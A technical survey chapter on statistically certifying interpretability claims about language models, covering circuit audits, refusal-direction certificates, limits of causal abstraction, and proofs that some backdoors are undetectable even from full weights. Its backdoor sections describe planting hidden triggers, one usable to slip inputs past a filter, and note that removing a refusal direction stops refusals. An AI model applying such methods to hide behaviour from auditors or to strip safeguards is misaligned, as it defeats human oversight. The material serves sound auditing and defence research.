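An auditor can allow for failures by keeping a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the auditor guesses that the true success rate is 0.95. A success is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, times as likely at that rate as at the 0.90 threshold, so each success multiplies the score by about 1.056. A failure is half as likely (0.05/0.10), so each failure halves the score. The auditor asserts the claim when the score reaches 20.

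If the true rate is exactly 0.90, the score stays level on average, because a 90% chance of multiplying by 1.056 and a 10% chance of halving balance out. If the true rate is lower, the score shrinks on average. A positive score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every trial, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or carry on for longer than planned, and the error level is still 5%. Statisticians call such a rule anytime-valid. The plan of 29 trials isn't anytime-valid, because an auditor who saw a failure and started again would get a second chance to assert a false claim.

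When the guess of 0.95 is right, the logarithm of the score grows on each trial by an average of

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.0167.$$

To reach 20 it has to grow by $\log 20 \approx 3.00$, which takes about 180 trials on average. He and colleagues prove that no certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually can have a lower average. The same calculation for other true rates, with the threshold still at 0.90 and the error level at 5%, gives:

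| True success rate | Growth per trial | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 0.92 | 0.0024 | 1,300 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 0.901 | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

If the true rate exceeds the threshold $\tau$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the growth per trial is close to $\Delta^2 / (2\tau(1-\tau))$, so halving $\Delta$ roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Tightening the error level from 5% to 1% has a much smaller effect. It increases the number of trials by only about half, because the number needed grows with the log of the inverse error level, which rises from $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ to $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

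The growth per trial is a special case of what He and colleagues call the information distance, $D^*$. In general, an auditor can choose among several kinds of experiment, and many different mechanisms would make the claim false. The definition covers both:

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big), \qquad \text{average trials} \ge \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}.$$

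Here $\theta$ is the model's actual mechanism, $\theta'$ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and $\alpha$ is the error level. $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of results that experiment $a$ gives under $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average growth of the log score per trial when the auditor compares $\theta$ with $\theta'$. The infimum corresponds to the $\theta'$ that is hardest to distinguish from $\theta$, and the maximum corresponds to the best share $w_a$ of trials for each experiment.

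An auditor doesn't know the true rate, so a practical certificate combines the scores for many guesses at it, which takes extra trials. The number of trials also depends heavily on the method. Asiaee certified that a set of 13 heads in GPT-2 small restores, on average, at least 90% of the lost margin on the Mary-and-John task. This took 102 trials with a method based on running scores and 1,875 with a simpler anytime-valid method that ignores how much the results vary.

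### What the experiment touches

More trials don't help if some false alternative would produce exactly the same results. In that case $D^* = 0$, and any valid certificate asserts the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs.

He and colleagues built two small networks that show this, each with four units that are either on or off. In the first, signals travel in loops. Each unit reads the other three and should turn on when an odd number of them are on, but it follows this rule only 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. The second is a chain without loops, in which each unit after the first correctly copies the one before it 69.7% of the time.

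The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later. In the looped network, the starting values of the other units cancel out because each counts twice, so only the input affects the output. In the chain, the input reaches the output through two copying steps. Both networks return the input value 57.8% of the time, regardless of the other units' starting values.

They nevertheless differ in integrated information, a measure from consciousness research of how much a network's influence on its own past and future states depends on its parts working together. Its value is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. No number of these input-output trials could certify that the looped network's value is above zero. But recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes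 about four trials, even with a sensor that misreads 10% of trials.

The networks match only at this delay, so reading the output after one step or three would also separate them. However, for any looped network of this type and any chosen delay, some loop-free network has the same input-output behaviour at that delay. An auditor with black-box access may therefore be able to rule out one alternative with a cleverer test, but others can remain.

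Recording only some of a model's internal units can also leave its mechanism undetermined. In a five-unit network with two unrecorded units, He and colleagues describe each unrecorded unit by its fidelity, which is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it computes perfectly. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 produce the same recordings of the other three units as fidelities of 0.50 and 0.64, because the product is 0.32 in both cases. Longer recordings don't help, but setting one unrecorded unit by hand once is enough to make the recordings differ. For some claims, an auditor therefore needs permission to change activations, because more logs from the developer would not be enough.

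### How the measured quantity bends

The size of a circuit is the smallest number of heads that switches the answer with a success rate above some threshold. It is convenient to report, but it can jump when the model has barely changed. If the success rate of the best pair of heads drops from just above the threshold to just below it, the size goes from two to three.

He and colleagues measured what this does to the cost of a certificate. They took GPT-2 small and the five models that differ only in their random seed, chose 14 influential heads in each, and recorded the outcome of swapping every subset of those heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They could then simulate 1,000 audits per model, with the threshold at 0.90:

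| Model | True claim | Success rate of best set | Median number of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | At most 3 heads suffice | 0.905 | 93,916 |
| Seed 343 | At most 2 heads suffice | 0.905 | 72,728 |
| Seed 49 | At most 2 heads suffice | 0.907 | 43,756 |
| Seed 777 | At most 2 heads suffice | 0.956 | 656 |
| Seed 21 | At most 2 heads suffice | 0.963 | 528 |
| Seed 81 | At most 2 heads suffice | 0.975 | 391 |

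Certifying the same true claim takes 186 times as many interventions in one of the five seed models as in another, even though all five have the same circuit size and are at least 98.9% accurate on the task. An auditor can anticipate this difference by running a small pilot, which shows how close the best set is to the threshold.

Ordinary training can move a model across the threshold. In the model with seed 21, the best pair's success rate was 0.958 after 200,000 training steps, fell to between 0.937 and 0.944 at the next three checkpoints, and ended at 0.963. With a threshold of 0.95, the circuit size therefore went from two to three and back to two, while task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

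Integrated information has the same kind of jump, and He and colleagues used it to study how the number of interventions needed varies over a large population. In 6,000 small networks, they examined the claim that integrated information exceeds half a bit. Whenever the claim was true, the value exceeded half a bit by at least 0.13 bits, but certifying it took 880 times as many interventions at the 99th percentile as at the median. In theory, the average number of interventions over such a population is infinite, because a few networks lie extremely close to the jump. An auditor therefore needs a fixed budget of interventions, and the report should list "not certified within the budget" as a possible outcome, separate from "false".

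### The logical form of the claim

An existential claim such as "at most three heads suffice" needs evidence for only one set, but there may be many sets to try, and trying more makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. A fair correction is to average the candidates' scores and assert the claim when the average reaches 20. With 470 candidates, one good candidate can raise the average to 20 by itself if its score reaches $20 \times 470 = 9{,}400$. The natural logarithm of that score is about 9.1, compared with 3.0 for the score of 20 needed with one candidate, so considering 470 candidates takes roughly three times as many interventions as considering one. He et al. call this a witness certificate. In their language models, a certificate that estimated every candidate's success rate needed 5 to 143 times as many interventions as a witness certificate.

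The auditor can test candidate sets as any search method proposes them, without a complete list, as long as each gets a weight when it is proposed, the weights add up to no more than 1, and only trials after the proposal count towards its score. With weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the number of trials needed depends on how early the search proposes a good candidate, not on how many sets exist. The search can use gradients, guesswork or advice from the developer, because a bad search can waste trials but can't raise the error level.

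The universal claim "no smaller set suffices" costs more. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate of set $S$ and $\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S, \tau)$ is its growth per trial against the threshold, the minimum costs are

$$\text{some set succeeds: } \min_S \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S,\tau)}, \qquad \text{no set succeeds: } \sum_S \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_S,\tau)},$$

where the minimum runs only over sets that do clear the threshold.

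One advantage of universal claims is that the auditor can test each set at the full 5% error level. If the claim is false, at least one set clears the threshold, and the auditor would have to wrongly rule out that set to assert the claim. The chance of that is at most 5%, no matter how many other sets are on the list. Most sets are also easy to rule out. The auditor can rule out a set that fails on its first two prompts, because a set with a success rate of 0.90 would fail both only 1% of the time.

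The number of interventions grows quickly with the size of the sets of heads to be ruled out. For the recall of capitals in Qwen2.5 3B, which has 576 heads, certifying that three heads are enough took 100 interventions. Ruling out each head on its own took 1,152, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took 331,456. On a task where three heads were not enough, ruling out all 31.7 million sets of three would take at least 63 million.

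### Batch estimates and earlier tests

Researchers usually just run a batch of prompts, calculate each candidate's success rate, and report any that exceeds the threshold. He et al. tested this practice on candidates whose true success rates were half a percentage point below the threshold. It produced a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

Much of this is sampling noise. A single set with a true success rate of 0.895 has more than a one in three chance of succeeding on over 90 of 100 prompts. The witness certificate produced no false assertions in 3,600 simulated audits of the language models. In a harder test on a small recurrent network, where all 42 candidates were exactly at the threshold, it produced one in 1.4% of 50,000 audits, within the 5% allowed.

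Earlier statistical work addressed different questions. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests for circuits that other researchers had already proposed. The strictest tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it eliminates the ability completely, and whether it needs all its connections. Two circuits that researchers had written into models by hand passed all three. The published circuits in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task and for choosing a later year passed none. Removing about 20% of the Mary-and-John circuit's connections, or half of the later-year circuit's, had little effect on how well each matched the full model.

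The failures are informative, but an auditor should be careful with the passes. The tests for equal performance and complete removal assume that the circuit is ideal, and it passes unless the data refute that assumption. A small experiment rarely refutes it, which makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. A certificate instead assumes that the claim is false, so a small experiment leaves the claim uncertified. Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests also put the burden of proof on the circuit, but it only has to do better than 90% of randomly chosen circuits.

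In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether repeated searches for a circuit give the same result. They ran searches based on attribution patching in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 datasets created by sampling the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping). On average, two of the resulting circuits had 56% of their combined connections in common. For circuits with ten connections each, that means sharing about seven. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect, with overlaps as low as 7% to 9% between one circuit and the typical one.

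Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The estimates from attribution patching often varied by more than their average. The circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which suggests the method may be less reliable on much larger models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%.

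This instability undermines any claim to have found "the" circuit for a task. It doesn't invalidate a witness certificate, which is about a particular set and doesn't depend on the search finding that set again. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a procedure that can wrap around any search method and guarantees that the resulting circuit is stable when the dataset changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses mathematical verification instead of sampling to prove that a circuit stays faithful for a continuous range of values in the components outside it. This removes the uncertainty about which replacement values to use, but the proof covers only a fixed list of reference inputs.

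### Registered audits of seven models

Simulated audits have known answers, whereas real ones do not. He and colleagues therefore also ran audits on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, the recall of capitals, and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, in 16 combinations of model and task. Each audit had five stages:

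1. Search for promising sets of heads on 256 pairs of prompts.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets in a pilot, usually with 4,000 further pairs.
3. Register the claims in a file, along with the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of interventions.
4. Run each certificate on newly drawn prompts until it succeeds or reaches its budget.
5. Check the certified set on 5,000 to 20,000 more pairs.

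They registered 224 claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice", with thresholds from 0.50 to 0.98. They attempted all but one, which would have taken too many interventions, and certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions each. All 220 certified sets exceeded their thresholds in the final check. The number of interventions fell within the registered range for 89% of them. The ranges were meant to contain 80%, so they were slightly too wide. The typical certificate needed three times the theoretical minimum number of interventions.

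The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 0.98. Each audit used all 200,000 interventions it was allowed, and the sets it tried most often had success rates between 0.9804 and 0.9810. At a true rate of 0.9804, the theoretical minimum is about 730,000 interventions on average, which explains why these audits ran out.

All 118 universal claims also succeeded, but they took almost 2.3 million interventions, compared with about 335,000 for the 220 existential ones. The upper and lower limits on circuit size matched in only 6 of the 16 combinations. For the largest model, the certified size at a threshold of 0.90 was somewhere between two and seven heads, because He and colleagues did not try to rule out pairs in models with more than 200,000 of them.

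These figures exclude the searches and pilots, which were most of the work. They used about 8 million interventions, though each took less compute than a live one because it reused stored activations. An external auditor would have to run that stage itself or rely on candidates from the developer. Relying on the developer's candidates is statistically safe for an existential claim, since the certificate is valid however the candidates were found.

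To show that they had fixed the claims in advance, He and colleagues stored a digital fingerprint of the registration file with their results. In a commercial audit, where the developer and perhaps the auditor want the claim to succeed, it would be better to deposit the file with a third party before the first live trial, so that outsiders can confirm the date.

The 5% error level applies to each claim separately. An exact circuit size depends on two or three certificates, so its chance of error could be as high as 15%. An auditor who wants a 5% limit for a whole report with 20 claims can set the level at 0.25% for each. This roughly doubles the minimum number of interventions, since $\log 400$ is about 6.0 and $\log 20$ is about 3.0.

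The same procedure produced the refusal certificates for five models, each after 120 to 200 live trials. With the certified direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the 572 requests in the test collection. It took 120 to 886 trials to certify that adding a direction makes a model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, and the actual refusal rates were 94.5% to 99.8%.

### Limits of these certificates

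One certificate in the refusal audits was valid but had little value. The smallest SmolLM2 model met the 90% threshold after 120 trials, as few as any other model needed. But it refused only 6% of harmful requests to begin with, so He and colleagues set it aside. They also identified refusals only by stock phrases, so gibberish would have counted as compliance here too.

He and colleagues tested models only up to 7.6 billion parameters. They ran the largest with its weights rounded to four bits, so its certificate is for that compressed version. For existential claims, the mathematics gets no harder as a model grows, provided that a search can still find a good candidate and each trial is practical to run. Universal claims do get harder, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads and the number of triples with the cube.

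The circuit audits also changed only attention heads at the last token of the prompt. Even if no pair of those heads suffices, a single MLP layer, a small group of neurons, or a head acting on an earlier token might. The certificates need only a series of successes and failures, so they would work equally well for other components, as they did for directions in the refusal audits. But an auditor has to choose the type of component in advance, and a model may not divide its computation along those lines.

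The prompts were narrow too. The Mary-and-John prompts came from 12 templates, and the prompts about capitals came from six templates and 67 countries. Success meant only that the model preferred one of two given answers. SmolLM2 1.7B preferred the right letter to the alternative on 98.3% of the multiple-choice questions, but the right letter was its most likely next token on only 7% of them. A certificate about how this model "answers multiple-choice questions" would therefore be about how it ranks two letters that it usually wouldn't produce. The guarantee also doesn't cover prompts that users write, unless the auditor samples from those.

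Finally, a sufficient set of heads may not be the mechanism the auditor cares about. Among the 14 heads they examined in GPT-2 small, He et al. found exactly one set of three that clears the 0.90 threshold on the Mary-and-John task, and its heads feed the heads that copy the name. Asiaee certified a different set of three for the same model and task, the copying heads themselves, which restored about 96% of the lost margin. The results are compatible because He et al. counted switched answers after a swap between two prompts, while Asiaee measured how much of the margin came back in a corrupted run. But an auditor who wanted to know which heads the model uses to find the name would have two valid certificates that identify different parts of the computation.

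## What cannot be proved about presence or absence

Some explanations of the same network pass the same test but describe different computations, so they conflict outright, unlike the two certificates for the Mary-and-John task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using networks so small that they could list a large share of the candidate explanations.

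### How many explanations fit one network

The main example is a network that computes XOR, or "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

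The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways. They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no errors. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations. They then started from two XOR algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

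Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

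An auditor can still certify that a circuit is sufficient, but the result undermines the inference from "this circuit can compute the answer" to "this is how the network computes it". So many circuits pass partly because the test removes the rest of the network, and a circuit that works alone may not be one that the intact network relies on.

Nobody can list every candidate in a language model, so the evidence there is less direct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters found different circuits when the inputs varied within one task, but that these circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies explanations filed as evidence, measured the same property and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. If this second result is typical, two auditors who both make defensible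 choices could file conflicting evidence.

A model can also use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, and circuits found on one variant carried over to the other in fewer than half of the pairs. When circuits do not carry over, the task may have no single mechanism.

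### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires the two not only to produce the same outputs, but also to respond in the same way when an experimenter changes corresponding steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this as having "the same counterfactual behavior".

The school algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has an intermediate value, the carry, which is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Replacing the first carry with the second changes the algorithm's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. If a network implements this algorithm, copying the activations that correspond to the carry from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 should also produce 81. The usual score is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

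The difficulty is in deciding which part of the activations corresponds to the carry. Researchers train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the activations $h$ in new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold the carry. They swap that coordinate and convert back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{27+64}) \text{ with its carry coordinate taken from } \phi(h_{18+11})\big).$$

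Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof makes four mild assumptions: the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps different inputs distinct, some activation in each layer can produce each output, and the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order. The theorem holds because the activations still contain the whole input, so a flexible enough map can run the algorithm itself and then pick activations that give the required answer.

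The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues trained maps for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps scored 100% on held-out examples from a version of the Mary-and-John task.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which amount to looking for a direction. In the same experiments, linear maps approached a perfect score only in a fully trained model. But this remedy assumes that models store information linearly, which may not always be true. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a second problem using the deliberately absurd rule that a sentence with a male subject takes a singular verb and one with a female subject takes a plural verb.

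Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second is −0.5 for both words, and the model produces a plural verb if it rises above zero. Patching along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt, gives

$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5),$$

so the verb becomes plural. It looks as if gender controls the verb, but the patch has merely used a difference in one coordinate to push the other. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case. Here neither coordinate has to be unused, since the model may need gender to choose between "he" and "she".

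Sutter and colleagues found such a feature for the absurd rule in Pythia 1B, and another for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where the hypothesis had looked plausible. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but a slightly more flexible map could control it using only two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The feature is sufficient to change the answer but apparently not necessary for addition, although later layers might have compensated for its removal.

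The same method could also link the carry to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense as a way to add. As a control, auditors can therefore repeat the search for an algorithm that the model plainly doesn't use, and on a copy of the model with random weights. If either scores about as well, the original score is not evidence of a mechanism.

### Choosing between explanations

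Many researchers prefer the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates them with a toy network that uses XOR ($\oplus$) to combine the outputs of six components: $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. Everything cancels except $x_2$. The first component alone gives this output, and so do the second and fourth together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. The two circuits share no components, and neither works if any of its components is removed.

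Some circuits called minimal contain unnecessary parts. A circuit of three components can fail when any one is removed, yet still work when the second and third are removed together. An auditor who calls a circuit minimal should therefore state whether they tried removing components one at a time or in every combination, and whether a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere. Even showing that no smaller circuit exists may not identify the correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different one.

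*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes broader criteria from the philosophy of science, motivated partly by two published explanations of the same model that seem valid but contradict each other. It favours explanations that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact, and successful on data not used to construct them. The last criterion is probably the most useful to auditors, because they can test rival explanations by comparing what each predicts for a new intervention. Simplicity is harder to apply because it has several measures, which may rank the same explanations differently.

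Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. This works well for the claim that erasing a direction stops refusals, but less well for the claim that a model refuses because it recognises harm. A rival explanation could predict the same behaviour on every prompt the auditor tried but different behaviour on the prompts users send.

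Another approach tests whether two models work in the same way without specifying how either works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by changing components outside its known circuit. They check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of the model it was made from than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if that model is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the comparison then can't tell the two models apart.

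They tested this on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Each model implemented one of six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

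Scoring how similar two models' mechanisms are could help an auditor check whether an update has changed a mechanism, or whether findings from a small model apply to a larger one. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the mechanism's circuit, so a wrong or incomplete circuit would undermine the comparison. A high score also shows only that the two models are alike, so if nobody has explained either one correctly, the auditor still can't name the mechanism.

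### Why a failed search is not a proof

If a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a billion, an auditor who tries a million random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Someone who knows the trigger can produce the behaviour every time, so its rarity in ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications, but this won't reveal that the company can get any application approved by changing a few digits.

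Examining a model's internals lets auditors search more widely, but it cannot prove that a mechanism is absent. An auditor who looks for linear directions, for example, may miss information stored in another form. A developer could also train a model to make its internals hard to read, so that even a thorough search finds little. A null result is stronger evidence of absence if blind tests show that the same search usually finds such mechanisms when they exist.

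### Backdoors that full weights do not reveal

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone can activate with a secret change to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the tester has all the weights and training data. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, some of which concern lattices, which are also used in modern cryptography.

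The theorem has a direct consequence for certificates. Let $\alpha$ be the error level and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference that any efficient test can detect between honestly trained and backdoored models. Then

$$\Pr(\text{certify} \mid \text{honest}) \le \Pr(\text{certify} \mid \text{backdoored}) + \varepsilon \le \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\varepsilon$ close to zero, a valid certificate of absence could pass only about 5% of honest models, so it would be useless. More experiments on the weights would not change this.

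The result with full weights covers two simple training methods, for networks with a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. Its theorem requires whole-number inputs within a fixed range, a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, and without any cryptographic assumption, the honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell them apart.

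The backdoor in this theorem lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help to get something past a filter. It relies on cryptography, which should prevent anyone else from finding such pairs efficiently. Honestly trained models of this type contain such pairs too. The backdoored model differs only in that its trainer knows how to find them, and no inspection of the weights can certify what a trainer knows.

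Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions: someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor's. Other work they describe covers some language models, but it is far from practical, and even its honest models need an unusual structure. These results rule out a general method that certifies the absence of undetectable backdoors from the weights of every possible network, but they don't show that chat models trained in the ordinary way contain such backdoors.

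Defences that don't depend on detection also have limits. Goldwasser and colleagues consider requiring proof that the training ran as specified, but this takes far more resources than the training itself and is harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise. Further training doesn't remove some backdoors. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the secret change that triggers it is.

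### Absence within a declared class

Proof becomes possible when the auditor narrows the claim. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) examines small classifiers of handwritten digits for one type of trigger, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels that is placed at the same position on every image and makes the model output a chosen digit. It tests whether any such patch works on at least 90% of images.

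One method draws five images at random and tries to prove that no patch at any position fools the model on all five. It calculates limits on what each neuron can output as the pixels in the patch vary, which covers every possible patch at once. If a patch with a 90% success rate existed, it would fool the model on all five images in at least $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of draws, so the proof could succeed on at most about 41%. If the proof succeeds clearly more often than that, the auditor can conclude, with a small chance of error, that no such patch exists. For one network with 30 hidden neurons, this took between 95 and 188 draws, depending on the digit.

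The strength of a proof depends heavily on the declared success rate. In another experiment, Pham and Sun checked 51 networks against a fixed set of 100 images. For 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target digit, they proved that no patch works on every image in the set, but a patch that works on 99 of them could still exist. They also found patches with a success rate of at least 80% for two digits in a network trained on clean data. Nobody had planted these, so a trigger can be present even when the developer is honest.

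Similar methods can verify claims about circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a network and its proposed circuit the same inputs and uses a verifier to check that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other across a continuous region of inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met this limit across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found using the verifier met it in every case and were only slightly larger. But finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and the networks were small image models. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

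The same work gives a way to prove that a circuit is the smallest possible without checking every smaller one. Suppose every working circuit must include at least one of components A and B, at least one of C and D, and also E. These groups don't overlap, so every working circuit has at least three components. The argument requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit, which the strict definition of "working" can guarantee under certain conditions. Where the argument applies, it could avoid much of the computation needed to test all combinations of attention heads.

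Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how a model works to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A proof can use this explanation to avoid checking most of the 16.8 million possible inputs, as long as it assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. This assumption is in effect an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values they could take.

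| Basis of the proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Splitting the model into its three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximating one path, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The last row shows how quickly worst-case assumptions can make a guarantee useless. This gets worse when a proof approximates several parts of the model, because it must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. In one case, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to be common in deeper networks, and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. That might make the method practical for larger models, but such estimates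 are a poor guide to backdoors.

High guaranteed accuracy doesn't exclude a backdoor either. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a backdoor may need only one such error. To prove that a trigger is absent from a class of inputs, the auditor has to bound the worst result within that class, because an average can hide the trigger.

### How to word a claim of absence

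Nobody can prove the claim "this model has no backdoor", and the claim "no deception mechanism was found" leaves out what the auditor looked for. The table gives two better claims, one about a trigger, following Pham and Sun, and one about a component, following He and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | Absence of a trigger | Absence of a component |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A digit classifier with 30 hidden neurons, these exact weights | Qwen2.5 3B, these exact weights |
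| Class ruled out | Every 3 by 3 patch at a fixed position | Every single attention head, changed at the last token |
| Effect | The model outputs "0" | Swapping the head's output switches the answer |
| Threshold | At least 90% of images | More than 90% of prompts |
| Inputs | Random images from the MNIST test set | Random prompts about capitals from the named templates |
| Tolerated error | 1% | 5% |
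| Outside the claim | Larger patches, patches that vary with the image, lower success rates | Groups of heads, neurons, earlier tokens, other prompts |

The row on what the claim does not cover is the one developers have most reason to leave out of a summary, and it is the hardest for readers to reconstruct. Pham and Sun's statistical test has no guarantee very close to its cut-off, so with their settings the 1% error level strictly applies only to patches that work on about 90.3% of images or more.

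The auditor should also report whether they proved the claim for every member of the class, inferred it from random samples, or combined the two, as Pham and Sun did. An auditor who only searched and found nothing should describe the search and avoid the word "absent".

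## Blind tests on models with planted mechanisms

To measure how often audits find hidden behaviours or objectives, researchers plant them in models. One group, the red team, trains a behaviour or objective into a model, and a second group, the blue team, has to work out what it is. The share of planted behaviours that the blue team finds is the detection rate of its methods. If the test also includes harmless models, the share of those that the team wrongly flags is the false-alarm rate. Researchers call the exercise an "auditing game" and the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

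Audits of ordinary models can't provide these figures. When auditors find nothing, nobody knows whether they were right or missed something, and a list of the problems they have found leaves out the ones they missed.

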